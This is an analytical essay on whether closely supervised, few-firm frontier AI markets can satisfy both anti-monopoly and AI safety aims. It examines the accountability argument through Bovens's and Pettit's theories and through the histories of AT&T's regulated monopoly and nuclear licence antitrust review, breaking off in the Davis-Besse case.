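# Accountability or the Number of Firms: Reconciling Anti-Monopoly and AI Safety Aims

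## The conflict between anti-monopoly and safety aims, and the accountability argument

Two groups of reformers want different things from frontier developers, the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The anti-monopoly camp consists of scholars, officials and campaigners who consider concentrated private economic power a public harm in itself. They want more firms in the market, each with less power. People who work on AI safety want dangerous models tested before release, protected from theft, and withheld if they would help an attacker. Few of them aim to reduce the number of developers, but many of their proposals probably would.

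The accountability argument is an attempt to satisfy both anti-monopoly and AI safety advocates. Its premise is that people object to monopoly because a monopolist answers to nobody. If that is the real objection, both groups might accept having only a few frontier developers, provided they were closely supervised and had legal duties to the public. Critics reply that this avoids the conflict between the two aims.

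### Why the two aims collide

Public Knowledge, a Washington advocacy group that works on technology policy, has a fairly typical anti-monopoly programme for AI. It asks for strong enforcement of existing antitrust laws, a statute to stop the big platforms from favouring their own products, utility-style rules to keep access to cloud computing fair, and public investment to make entry cheaper. It also wants publicly run AI systems to compete with private ones. The group argues that even the threat of competition makes a company pay more attention to its customers. It still expects the market to concentrate, because skilled researchers are few and training hardware is expensive.

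Safety rules tend to raise the cost of entry. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes two licences a government could require, a deployment licence before a developer releases a new model widely and a development licence before the training run. The development licence could oblige the developer to secure its models against theft, keep registers of incidents and assess risks in advance. The argument for licensing this early is that someone may steal or leak a model before its developer releases it. But a development licence is also harder for a newcomer to get, because the firm has to pay the costs before it has anything to sell.

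A security programme may cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs Google, and the start-up has far less revenue to cover it. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), a law article opposed to licensing, predicts an "insurmountable" barrier for many would-be entrants and a stronger position for incumbents. The height of the barrier would depend on which firms the rule covers. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a US agency to approve frontier models, would have the agency set a threshold, adjust it as the technology changes, and set lighter requirements for models it judges less risky, based partly on the firm's history. This would spare small companies while they stay small, but a company would face the full cost at about the time it became a serious challenger, when it would have little history to show. The proposal itself lists preserving a competitive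 market among the challenges the agency would face.

Limits on releasing model weights close another route to competition. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without paying to train one. Opponents of concentration therefore value open weights as a source of rivals. But as the AI researchers Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez pointed out in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* in June 2026, nobody has a way to enforce safeguards on a model once its weights circulate widely.

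Antitrust law can hinder safety too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that competition policy helps prevent power from concentrating in a few large companies, and notes that the industry already depends on TSMC, which has a near monopoly on advanced semiconductors. But the paper warns that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter frontier developers from working together on safety. Some safety writers go further and regard rivalry itself as a hazard, because developers racing one another may skimp on precautions.

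### The argument in four steps

Stated in full, the accountability argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm of monopoly is unchecked power.
2. Public supervision can check that power.
3. A few frontier developers are easier to supervise than many.
4. Therefore a few frontier developers, under supervision and with legal duties to the public, can meet both the anti-monopoly aim and the safety aim.

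The legal duties in the conclusion are public-interest obligations, which include economic duties such as fair access for customers and limits on price, and safety duties such as independent testing and incident reporting. The conclusion follows only for a regime that has both kinds of duty and someone able to enforce both, because neither kind addresses the harms covered by the other. For example, an agency that only tests whether models could help bomb-makers would not stop a developer from cutting off a customer to favour its own product.

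Premise 3 also has a modest and an ambitious version. The modest version is that high costs have already left only a few frontier developers, so governments should supervise those few. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offered something like this at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). He told Senator Cory Booker that few companies would have the resources to train true frontier models, and, as GeekWire reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*, he wanted oversight to focus on them, including OpenAI. The ambitious version is that governments may reduce the number of developers because fewer are easier to supervise. Altman's remark doesn't support that version. His enthusiasm for oversight also didn't last. According to Fortune (2025), he told senators two years later that America needed "sensible regulation"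 that "does not slow us down".

Anti-monopoly writers dispute part of every premise. Some deny that unchecked power is the only harm. A column on cloud computing in The Nation (2025) argued that concentration greatly raises the risk of widespread system failure. Even if a supervisor questions a cloud provider closely, an outage there will still hit a great many customers at once.

The doubt about supervision (premise 2) is more than a century old. Louis Brandeis, the lawyer who advised Woodrow Wilson in the 1912 presidential election, argued against Theodore Roosevelt that there was no such thing as a good monopoly and that government should regulate competition instead of monopolies, as Washington Monthly's *Power to the People* (2017) recounts. Those who accept the accountability argument side with Roosevelt. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives a modern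 reason to agree with Brandeis. A concentrated market raises the financial stakes for each company, which could increase the already substantial lobbying and lead to more regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to favour the industry it governs. If that is right, premise 3 is also doubtful, because regulators would have fewer firms to inspect but each firm would be richer and better connected.

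The legal scholar Julie Cohen points out in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* that nobody has ever made the owners of the largest technology platforms accept more accountability as a condition of growing larger. The whole accountability argument depends on imposing that condition, though the lack of precedent does not prove it impossible.

Safety writers are more inclined to grant that a few developers are easier to watch. They worry about premise 2 because ordinary enforcement punishes a breach only after it has happened, as *Frontier AI Regulation* notes, and the harm from a highly capable system might be irreversible. They therefore think supervisors must be able to stop a release or a training run beforehand, which again requires the licence and the burden it places on new entrants.

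### What counts as accountability

Almost everybody favours accountability, so appealing to it proves very little until the term is defined. The usual starting point is a 2007 paper by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines the term as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

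Accountability differs from merely supplying information because the actor may face consequences, though the forum need not use its power or impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce anything and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. A consequence may be a fine, a veto over the actor's decision, or only disgrace. Bovens's example of disgrace is the European commissioner Edith Cresson, whose career fell apart under bad publicity after allegations of nepotism. He regards accountability as mainly retrospective, but the power to veto a decision is the part of his scheme closest to what safety writers want from a licence.

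A developer that posts a safety report on its website has been transparent, but it has not been held to account unless a particular body can question the report and act on it. Consultation is not accountability either, because it seeks people's views beforehand and involves no judgement of what the actor then does. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold the organisation to account. A company's promise to behave responsibly is at most evidence of the virtue, but the premise that supervision can check private power depends on the mechanism.

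By this definition, competition checks power but is not a form of accountability. A customer who moves to a rival imposes a consequence on the firm, but the firm does not have to explain itself to anyone. Many anti-monopoly writers use the word more broadly. Public Knowledge calls government and competition "dual accountability mechanisms", and fears that a group of perhaps four AI companies would escape both. Its complaint is the same under either definition, because it wants both government supervision and competition to check these companies' power.

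Bovens's definition turns into four questions that one can put to any regime for supervising powerful firms. The dispute over market structure (how many firms there are, how large they are, how easily others can enter, and which related businesses they own) supplies a fifth:

1. Who must answer?
2. To whom?
3. With what information?
4. Under what sanction?
5. Would more firms have changed the result?

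An assessment of accountability should consider how strong the sanctions are, as well as whether they exist. Bovens includes informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, and counts embarrassment as a consequence, so some very weak arrangements pass his test. An evening of bad press and the loss of a licence both count as consequences, but a company with billions at stake will respond to them very differently.

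In the arrangement for outside testing of AI models that Asawa and Gonzalez describe, developers decide which evaluators get access, when they get it, what information they see, what the test covers and how much of the result becomes public. Evaluators examine the developers' conduct, but the developers control the information and can withdraw it. More developers would not obviously help, because each new one could set its own terms in the same way.

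### Domination and the number of firms

The claim that unchecked power is the harm of monopoly comes from the republican tradition in philosophy, which takes the slave's dependence on a master as the model of unfreedom. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026), the tradition's best-known living exponent, says that a person suffers domination in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. To interfere is to remove an option, replace it with a worse one, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. The traditional word for such a power is "arbitrary", which Pettit uses to mean unchecked, whether or not the holder uses the power badly.

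His example is an employee whose employer could fire them for speaking out for or against the government, but lets them say what they please at election time. The employee can speak freely only because the employer permits it. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, makes the same point with a doorkeeper. Every door in front of you may be open, but if a doorkeeper, whether a person or a corporation, can shut any of them at discretion, that doorkeeper is ultimately in charge.

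A software company that builds its product on one developer's model is in a position similar to the employee's if the developer can withdraw access whenever it likes. The comparison is imperfect because Pettit is concerned with individual people, and he objects most strongly to power over their basic liberties, such as speech, association and choice of work. Losing a software contract would usually be a less serious case. His objection would apply more directly to a developer that could shut individuals out of a tool they need for work or public debate.

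On this view, the number of power-holders does not determine whether people are dominated. A modern labour market has many employers, yet Pettit lists employers' bargaining advantage over workers among the conditions that make domination likely. A state is a single body with enormous power over everyone in its territory, but Pettit (2012) argues in *On the People's Terms* that its coercion does not dominate people insofar as they share equally in control over those who govern.

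The number of firms still matters as a means to accountability. A supplier has little power over customers who can easily leave, and rivals give them somewhere to go. Rivals do much less for people who are not customers. Someone hurt in an attack planned with a model's help cannot protect themselves by switching providers, and for that person, more unsupervised developers may mean more places the harm could come from.

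K. Sabeel Rahman, a law professor at Cornell and a former federal regulatory official, has done the most to apply this idea against private economic power. Rahman (2016), in *Democracy Against Domination*, draws on Brandeis and the philosopher John Dewey to argue that democracy is threatened by economic domination and by the public's weakened ability to hold companies and policymakers accountable. Rahman (2017), in the article *Democracy against domination*, distinguishes one actor's domination of another, such as a corporation's domination of its workers, from the "structural" domination exerted by a diffuse and decentralised system. Breaking up a large firm may reduce the first kind of domination without changing the second.

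Rahman comes close to stating the first premise outright when he writes about technology platforms. In his essay *Monopoly Men*, he argues that the problem is "not just raw 'bigness'" but private control over the infrastructure on which other people depend. In *Artificial Sovereigns*, he argues more generally that power need not disappear so long as people can contest it. He offers three kinds of remedy: public voice and oversight; limits on the firm itself, including structural separation, which bars a company from owning businesses at two levels of a supply chain; and changes in the wider market so that rivals check one another. He thinks public utility law combines all three.

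Rahman still includes antitrust among his remedies, and he holds that society should not permit technological power it cannot contest or control, so he should not be read as defending a few well-supervised giant companies. Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, describes his book as a rejection of elite "managerial government", which rules out handing the problem to a small body of experts. Pettit faces an older version of the same difficulty, because whoever protects people from private masters must also be kept in check. A regulator that answers to nobody, or only to the companies, would add another gatekeeper that the public cannot hold to account.

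Brandeis belongs to this tradition too. Rahman quotes his warning that a benevolent absolutism is still an absolutism, and Brandeis wanted government to protect competition. So people can agree that unchecked power is the harm and still disagree about how many firms there should be, because they disagree about whether supervision works.

### Who defends the argument

Few authors defend the whole argument, and most accept only some of its premises. A weaker claim is more common, that competition and safety need not exclude each other. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) takes this position. It argues that voluntary codes are inadequate because the least careful company can undo the work of the rest and nobody can enforce the code. It instead proposes safety standards written by companies and civil society under supervision, market rewards for firms that exceed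 those standards, and continuing oversight with penalties. Its models include FINRA, an industry body that regulates parts of American finance under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

This mainly defends premise 2. Brookings wants the antitrust investigations of AI companies to continue and regrets that a handful of firms control frontier development. Cooperation on safety should not cover prices, output or business plans, and the government should say so in advance, as the two US antitrust agencies did for the sharing of cyber-threat information in 2014. The comparison is only partly helpful, because technical data about an attack reveals little about a company's commercial strategy, while an agreement to delay a dangerous model would directly affect output. The 2014 statement offers no guidance on such agreements.

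In an essay subtitled "AI's False Dichotomy", Asawa and Gonzalez reject both unrestricted open weights and trust in a few private labs. They want new non-profit institutions with enough money, computing power and talent to work at the frontier, train researchers and advise governments. They argue that regulation will fail if the expertise stays inside the companies, because the regulator must then learn what to ask from the firms it is questioning. This directly challenges premise 3, since having only a few developers does not help with that problem and may make it worse. They leave the design of the institutions open and say little about how they would keep up with the companies' spending, beyond hoping for permanent support from government, industry and philanthropy. Industry money could bring back the conflict of interest that the institutions are meant to remove.

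Other writers support supervision as a second-best option. Public Knowledge thinks the likely dominance of a few companies makes strong regulation more urgent, but it does not give up on competition. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, thinks it unrealistic to expect regulation to disperse the power of firms that own and coordinate so much computing capacity, data and money. Common-carrier rules, which would require these firms to serve all customers without discrimination, might at least help stop them from extending that power into the businesses built on top of their models.

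## The Bell System: a private monopoly under public regulation

The idea that public supervision can make monopoly tolerable was a national issue in the American presidential election of 1912. Its main advocate lost, but the telephone industry later operated under something close to his plan for about seventy years. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) owned most of the country's local telephone companies, the main long-distance network, the factories that made the equipment and the laboratory that designed it. State and federal commissions regulated the prices and service of this group, known as the Bell System. It is one of the longest tests of the accountability argument's second premise, that supervision can check private power.

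### The election of 1912

Theodore Roosevelt, a former president running for the new Progressive Party, wanted the government to supervise the trusts, the huge combinations that dominated industries such as oil, steel and tobacco. In an essay reprinted by Standard Ebooks, he called antitrust law inadequate by itself and government policy towards business chaotic. He had some reason to say so, since the government was then suing to dissolve the steel trust, partly for buying the Tennessee Coal and Iron Company, a purchase he had gone along with as president. His party proposed a standing federal commission to supervise the trusts.

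Woodrow Wilson, the Democratic candidate, called private monopoly "indefensible and intolerable" in speeches collected as *Woodrow Wilson's Progressive Program* (1912). He did not object to a firm that beat its competitors fairly, and he believed the law could stop unfair methods. He also distrusted those who would supervise monopolies. In *Benevolence, or Justice?*, he noted that George W. Perkins, who had organised the steel and harvester trusts, was a conspicuous backer of the party that proposed to regulate them. In September 1912, Wilson said he did not want experts behind closed doors in Washington playing providence to him.

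Wilson was less sure what to do instead. On 27 September he telegraphed Brandeis to ask for "the actual measures by which competition can be effectively regulated". On 1 November, four days before the vote, Brandeis and Charles Van Hise, the president of the University of Wisconsin, spoke at an Economic Club of New York meeting on regulating competition versus regulating monopoly. Roosevelt had quoted Van Hise when accepting his party's nomination.

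### Why Brandeis doubted regulated monopoly

A year later Brandeis restated the dispute in Harper's Weekly, in *The Solution of the Trust Problem*. He wrote that people who favour regulating monopoly do not fear commercial power of any size so long as methods exist to regulate it. His own side believed that no method of regulation could remove "the menace inherent in private monopoly", and that if an industry really needed a monopoly, the public should own it. He called the difference between the two policies "fundamental and irreconcilable".

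Brandeis argued that the trusts had not earned their position. In his view, firms suppressed competition by agreeing to combine or by crushing rivals with secret railway rebates, espionage and prices below cost, never by being more efficient. The Benton Institute's *Louis Brandeis* quotes him attributing the trusts' great profits mainly to "monopolistic power". If he was right, the public would lose little by restoring competition and did not need to accept monopoly to get cheap goods.

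Brandeis also saw how hard it would be for a regulator to learn the facts. In a 1915 essay collected in *Business—A Profession* (1925), he wrote that fair dealing with a utility depends on knowing what its plant cost and what it costs to run. A price agreed between an independent buyer and seller is ordinarily good evidence of value. But one man might direct a utility, lend it money as a banker, sell it equipment as a manufacturer and build its plant as a contractor, and the prices he agreed with himself would be poor evidence. AT&T bought most of its equipment from Western Electric, a manufacturer it owned, so a telephone regulator would face almost exactly this problem.

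Brandeis's gravest objection was that concentrated financial power unduly influenced even the best men. He had watched this happen with the New York, New Haven and Hartford Railroad, whose merger plans he fought for years. Massachusetts barred railroads from buying street railways without the legislature's permission, but according to him, the New Haven bought nearly 500 miles of trolley lines there in three years without it. When legislators took up the matter in June 1906, the railroad's president promised through a lawyer to buy no more until they had settled the merger question. The legislature adjourned without acting, and the railroad kept buying lines.

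Sallet's *Brandeis, Competition, and Sectorial Regulation* points out that even Brandeis accepted regulated monopolies in local gas, water and telephone service, and thought that setting rates for such services was radically different from setting industrial prices. But he wanted regulators to preserve and create competition wherever they could. His exception for local telephone lines did not obviously extend to factories making telephones.

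*American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law* (Novak, 2023) traces the modern American system of economic regulation to the antimonopoly movement. Utility regulation was therefore more than a concession to big business. Roosevelt's camp, which wanted to supervise large firms, and Brandeis's, which wanted to break them up, both came out of that movement.

### The terms of AT&T's monopoly

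Wilson won, and in 1914 Congress passed two laws to strengthen competition, but the telephone industry was already moving away from it. After the original Bell patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent companies entered the market, and by 1907 they had close to half of the country's telephones. Rival networks often did not connect, so a shop might need two telephones to reach all its customers. AT&T bought many independents and refused others the use of its long-distance lines, which drew the attention of the Justice Department.

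In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, wrote to the Attorney General that AT&T would sell its stake in the Western Union telegraph company, stop buying competing telephone companies unless regulators approved, and connect independent companies to its long-distance network. The government accepted this offer, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, and did not break up AT&T. The commitment did little to preserve local competition. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the federal railway regulator approved them.

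The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to supervise interstate service, while state commissions supervised local service. Interstate carriers had to serve anyone who made a reasonable request, publish their prices in documents called tariffs, charge just and reasonable rates and avoid unjust discrimination. The Act's purpose was to bring telephone service to everyone in the country, so far as possible, at reasonable charges. This is what "universal service" means today, but when Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, made the phrase a company slogan around 1908, he mostly meant one connected network in place of several.

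Formally, this arrangement met Bovens's definition of accountability, because AT&T had to justify its rates to a commission that could demand its accounts and reject its tariffs.

### Rate-of-return regulation and the incentive to over-invest

The main economic control on AT&T was a ceiling on profit. American commissions let a utility charge prices designed to yield no more than a permitted return on its capital, as *The Effect of "Fair Value" Rate Base Valuation in Telephone Regulation* (1976) explains. The formula is:

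Allowed revenue = operating costs + (permitted rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the plant the company uses to provide service. Operating costs include wages, taxes and depreciation. If a company has operating costs of $600 million, a rate base of $1 billion and a permitted return of 8%, it may earn a return of $80 million, so the commission sets prices to bring in $680 million.

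The permitted return depends heavily on how the commission values the plant. Some commissions used its original cost, some the cost of rebuilding it, and others a "fair value" between the two. If the same plant would cost $1.5 billion to rebuild, valuing it at that cost raises the permitted return from $80 million to $120 million without changing the service.

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, identified a deeper problem. A company whose profit depends on its capital has a reason to use too much capital. Suppose that investors require only 6%, while the commission permits 8%. The company can spend $100 million on automatic equipment that would save $4 million a year in running costs, after depreciation. The capital costs $6 million a year, so the project wastes $2 million a year and a firm in a competitive market would turn it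 down. The regulated company gains from it:

| | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $600m | $596m |
| Rate base | $1,000m | $1,100m |
| Permitted return at 8% | $80m | $88m |
| Allowed revenue | $680m | $684m |
| Return investors require at 6% | $60m | $66m |
| Profit above that | $20m | $22m |

Customers pay $4 million more. Half of it covers the waste and half is extra profit.

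Let *r* be the cost of capital, *s* the permitted return and *w* the wage. A firm that minimises its costs replaces workers with machines until the extra output from a unit of capital, divided by the extra output from a unit of labour, equals *r*/*w*. When regulation caps its return at *s*, the firm acts as though capital cost *r* − λ(*s* − *r*)/(1 − λ), where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how tightly the cap binds. Because *s* is greater than *r*, this is less than the true cost, so the firm uses more capital than the cheapest method needs.

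Averch and Johnson found that the same incentive could harm competitors. A regulated firm may enter another regulated market at a loss, because its plant there also joins the rate base. Suppose $100 million of new plant earns $5 million, but the capital costs $6 million. If regulators allow the company to earn $8 million on that plant, it can collect the remaining $3 million from its telephone customers. A rival with lower costs but no captive customers might have to leave the market.

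The effect occurs only if the permitted return exceeds the cost of capital and customers are willing to pay the higher price. Long gaps between price reviews weaken it, because the company keeps any savings in the meantime. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) lists four studies from the 1970s that found excess capital, but they looked at electric utilities. Averch and Johnson claimed only that their model helped to explain how telephone and telegraph firms behaved. The example above is not an estimate of what AT&T wasted.

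The FCC did not apply the formula very strictly. Until the 1970s it relied mostly on what it called "continuous surveillance", and took credit for voluntary price cuts that AT&T could afford because its costs were falling. When it opened a formal inquiry in the 1960s, it asked, among other things, whether the other Bell companies paid reasonable prices to Western Electric, a problem Brandeis had described fifty years earlier.

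### Telephones, Bell Labs and other people's equipment

The share of American households with a telephone rose from about 37% in 1940 to about 90% in 1970. It is hard to say how much regulation contributed to this growth, because incomes rose quickly after the war and telephones had also spread quickly before 1913, when AT&T had far more competition. Still, AT&T and the commissions kept prices averaged across the country, so that a call between small towns cost about as much as a call of the same length between big cities. An unregulated monopolist would have had little reason to do this.

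Bell Laboratories was the other large benefit of the Bell monopoly. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and the silicon solar cell in 1954, and Claude Shannon developed information theory there. A monopoly with steady, regulated income could pay for research that might take decades to be useful. Harold Greene, the federal judge who approved the break-up of the Bell System, accepted much of this argument in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1982), agreeing that the laboratory's links with a manufacturer and a telephone network had helped its work.

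Supervision did much less for anyone who wanted to sell equipment to telephone users. AT&T's tariffs banned attachments from other suppliers. One of these was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and the FCC sided with AT&T in 1955. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in 1956, eight years after the complaint.

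The Carterfone linked two-way radios to the telephone network. In a broader ruling prompted by the device, the FCC decided in 1968 that AT&T could not ban equipment that did not harm the network. AT&T then let customers connect outside equipment only through a protective device that it supplied. It argued that bad equipment could put dangerous voltages on the line or disrupt other people's calls. Some independent experts, including a National Academy of Sciences panel, agreed that the network needed protection.

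The safety concern was real, but Greene described evidence that AT&T demanded the device for equipment that almost certainly could do no harm, supplied it late, and made it more elaborate and expensive than necessary. AT&T did not require the device for identical equipment that it sold itself. The FCC eventually imposed the alternative, a certification programme that let customers plug in any equipment that met a published technical standard. The network went on working as before, and at trial AT&T could not prove any actual harm from the change. The FCC shared the blame for the delay, because certification had come up as early as 1968 but the agency did not ask for comments on its proposed technical standards until 1975.

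### The 1956 consent decree

The Justice Department had tried to change the industry's structure much earlier. In 1949 it sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolising the telephone equipment market, and asked the court to make AT&T give up Western Electric. Greene recounts what followed, drawing largely on a congressional investigation published in 1959. AT&T asked the Defense Department for help, and in 1953 the Secretary of Defense sent the Attorney General a letter, written by AT&T, urging him to settle without separating the companies because a split would harm vital defence projects. According to a memorandum by AT&T's general counsel, the Attorney General told him that year that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case".

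In January 1956, AT&T agreed to a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, that let it keep Western Electric. AT&T had to limit its business to regulated communications, and Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that the Bell System used. AT&T also had to license its patents to all applicants, free for existing patents and for a royalty on later ones. A federal judge in New Jersey approved the decree after a brief hearing.

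In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) used the patent licences to test whether opening a dominant firm's patents leads other people to invent more. They counted later patents' citations to Bell's patents, as a sign that inventors were building on them. They compared these with citations to closely matched patents that Bell did not own, since citations to a whole field might rise for reasons unrelated to the decree. They found that compulsory licensing raised follow-on innovation by 17%, mainly through young and small companies.

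In the version they published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues reported that the increase lasted but appeared only outside telecommunications. A likely reason is that a licence to make better telephone equipment was worth little while the Bell companies bought from Western Electric. Newcomers in other fields could use the patents and find customers. Citations are only a rough measure of invention, and a matched comparison cannot exclude every other cause. Even so, the pattern suggests that a public duty can greatly benefit the wider economy and still fail in the market where the monopolist controls the customers.

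### The second suit and the break-up

The Justice Department sued again in November 1974, when long-distance competition was at stake as well as equipment. Companies such as MCI wanted to carry calls between cities by microwave radio, but they needed AT&T's local lines to reach their customers. Greene described how AT&T hindered them by allowing its network to connect with a rival's only at the customer's own premises. A customer in St. Louis, for example, might want a rival to carry calls to Chicago and AT&T to carry them on to Bethesda, Maryland. Without an office in Chicago, the customer had to buy the whole route from one company, which made it hard for a rival to start small.

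AT&T replied that it was protecting universal service. Suppose a call costs 10 cents to carry on a busy route and 30 cents on a quiet one, and the company charges 20 cents on both. A rival can offer the busy route at 15 cents and leave AT&T with the quiet one. AT&T called this creamskimming. The concern was reasonable, because an obligation to charge everyone the same price is hard to combine with free entry. Greene answered that the FCC had clearly begun to promote competition by the mid-1970s and had never directly forbidden AT&T to vary its prices by route.

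The trial also showed how little anyone could establish about AT&T's costs. The company had always claimed that long-distance calls subsidised local service, government witnesses testified to the reverse, and the court never settled the question. Although the FCC had supervised AT&T for nearly fifty years, Greene found the company's cost data "often confusing, incomplete, and inaccurate".

Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T, Walter Hinchman and Bernard Strassburg, gave the most damaging evidence. They testified that the FCC could not effectively enforce the laws governing AT&T and never had been able to. They blamed the agency's organisation and budget, and the difficulty of getting information from the company. By 1980 the Bell System took in more than $50 billion a year, almost 2% of US gross national product, and employed over a million people. Greene saw no reason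 to expect a poorly financed and poorly staffed agency to do better against such a company in future.

AT&T and the government settled in January 1982, before the trial ended. They tried to avoid a full public review by presenting the deal as a modification of the 1956 decree. Judge Greene called that reasoning disingenuous at best and insisted on a review, which drew more than 600 comments. He considered an injunction with court-appointed supervisors as an alternative but thought it would recreate the FCC's bureau inside a court. He also thought selling off Western Electric and Bell Labs would leave AT&T in control of both local and long-distance calls.

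The final decree, the *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), separated AT&T from its 22 local operating companies on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The local companies had to give every long-distance carrier connections equal in type, quality and price, and could not make equipment or carry long-distance calls. This structural separation reduced what a regulator had to find out, because a local company that made no telephones had no reason to obstruct another company's.

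### Did the bargain work?

Hundreds of people asked the government or the court to leave AT&T alone. Many said it gave excellent, affordable service, including to people on modest incomes and in thinly populated areas. Greene did not really contradict them, and wrote that the people who ran the Bell System seemed mostly to have avoided exploiting its central position. A defender of the bargain can add that the FCC and the courts eventually opened the equipment and long-distance markets, and that much of the alleged misconduct hurt would-be competitors more directly than subscribers.

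Greene concluded that the Bell System had been "neither effectively regulated nor fully subjected to true competition". He needed only to decide whether the settlement served the public interest, so he never ruled that AT&T had broken the law, and he thought parts of the government's case were weak. The evidence on equipment purchases, for example, came to just sixteen episodes. But he had another reason for approving the break-up that did not depend on misconduct. He wrote that good managers did not guarantee good successors, and that one company should not control an industry so important to political and economic life. Pettit objects to the kindly master on the same ground. Greene took it as a reason to break up the company because he had just heard why regulators were unlikely to check its power.

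Both accounts are plausible because they judge supervision on different tasks. Supervision probably helped to extend service, which a commission could check by counting telephones and comparing prices. It did badly at protecting rivals, because regulators had to know AT&T's internal costs and respond to each new tactic. Customers would have benefited from more equipment makers and long-distance carriers, and eventually did. It is less clear that more firms would have helped in local service, where the companies were still monopolies under state regulation even after 1984, much as Brandeis had been willing to accept.

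The FCC became busier after the break-up because it had to oversee competing carriers. The new structure did not last, and by the end of 2006 mergers had combined six of the seven regional companies formed from AT&T's local business into two firms, Verizon and a new AT&T.

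## Nuclear power licences: safety and antitrust review of the same companies

Between 1970 and 2005, a company that wanted to run a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States had to satisfy one federal agency about both safety and competition. The agency could refuse a licence to a dangerous plant and could also make the owner open its power lines to smaller competitors. It could set its terms while a company still needed permission to build, whereas the FCC had spent decades trying to open an existing telephone network to AT&T's rivals. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has cited nuclear power as a precedent in the debate over AI.

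### Competition as a condition of a reactor licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. Taxpayers had paid for much of the research, which was one reason to worry about large utilities keeping the benefits for themselves. Section 105(c) of the Act therefore required the commission to get the Attorney General's advice on competition before it licensed a commercial plant. This had little effect at first, because it applied only to types of reactor that the commission had formally found to have "practical value", and the commission licensed the early power plants as research and development instead.

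Congress closed this gap in December 1970 by dropping the required finding of practical value for commercial licences, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. It also gave the Attorney General 180 days to advise instead of 90 and let him take part in hearings as a party, according to the notes to the Code's *Antitrust provisions governing licenses*. The commission then had to decide whether the licensed activities would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". If so, it could attach conditions to the licence.

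This test was easier to meet than the one in an ordinary antitrust suit, because nobody had to prove that the company had broken the law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited the test, along with the safety rules, when it took over reactor licensing in 1975.

### The Davis-Besse antitrust case

In August 1969, two Ohio utilities, Toledo Edison and Cleveland Electric Illuminating, applied to build the 906-megawatt Davis-Besse reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. The City of Cleveland had its own small electricity system, which competed with Cleveland Electric and traditionally charged less but was less reliable. In July 1971 the city asked for an antitrust hearing. The commission had already issued a construction permit subject to the antitrust review, so the utilities could build without waiting for the result. The case later grew to cover four more planned reactors, two of them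 at a site called Perry.

The two utilities belonged to a pool of five companies, the Central Area Power Coordination group (CAPCO). According to the NRC's *Initial Decision (Antitrust)* (1977), the five controlled more than 90% of the generating capacity and high-voltage transmission in their combined territory. They shared reserves, sold one another cheap surplus power and carried electricity for one another over their lines (known as wheeling). With minor exceptions, they refused to do any of this for smaller utilities that might compete with them.

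A town that needs 50 megawatts, owns one 50-megawatt generator and has no connection to its neighbours must keep a second generator idle in case the first breaks down. A member of the pool can avoid that cost by borrowing power. Several isolated systems in the area had stopped generating their own electricity. The licensing board that heard the case accepted that some had been too small or badly run, but it found that the five companies' policies had contributed substantially to this.

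The hearing also uncovered facts that a regulator might never have found in a company's accounts. In February 1976 one of the companies disclosed maps of agreements dividing territory between Toledo Edison and its competitors. The disclosure also indicated that a Toledo Edison vice-president had ordered relevant files destroyed in 1970 and 1971. The regulator did not have to work out by itself what to ask, because the city and the Justice Department were parties to the case and could demand documents.

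The board connected this conduct to the reactors in two ways. The five new units would add 4,500 megawatts to the pool's 13,000, and the companies expected the electricity to be cheap. The companies also planned new shared transmission lines, which would make it even harder for a small utility to do without the companies' network. The board added that even good conduct by the companies would not have removed its concern if the new plants had suddenly made it harder for others to compete.

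An appeal board modified the conditions in 1979. The D.C. Circuit's *City of Cleveland v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1995) describes both the earlier conduct and the final terms:

| What the companies had done | What their licences required |
|---|---|
| Refused to carry power for competing utilities | Connect their lines with competitors' lines and carry power for them |
| Kept competitors out of the pool | Open membership to competitors in the territory |
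| Refused to share reserves | Share reserves with connected utilities that generated power |
| Sold power only to utilities that agreed to fix rates or accept other restrictive terms | Stop making sales depend on dividing up customers or giving up other supplies |
| Planned reactors that would strengthen their position | Give competitors access to power from the reactors |

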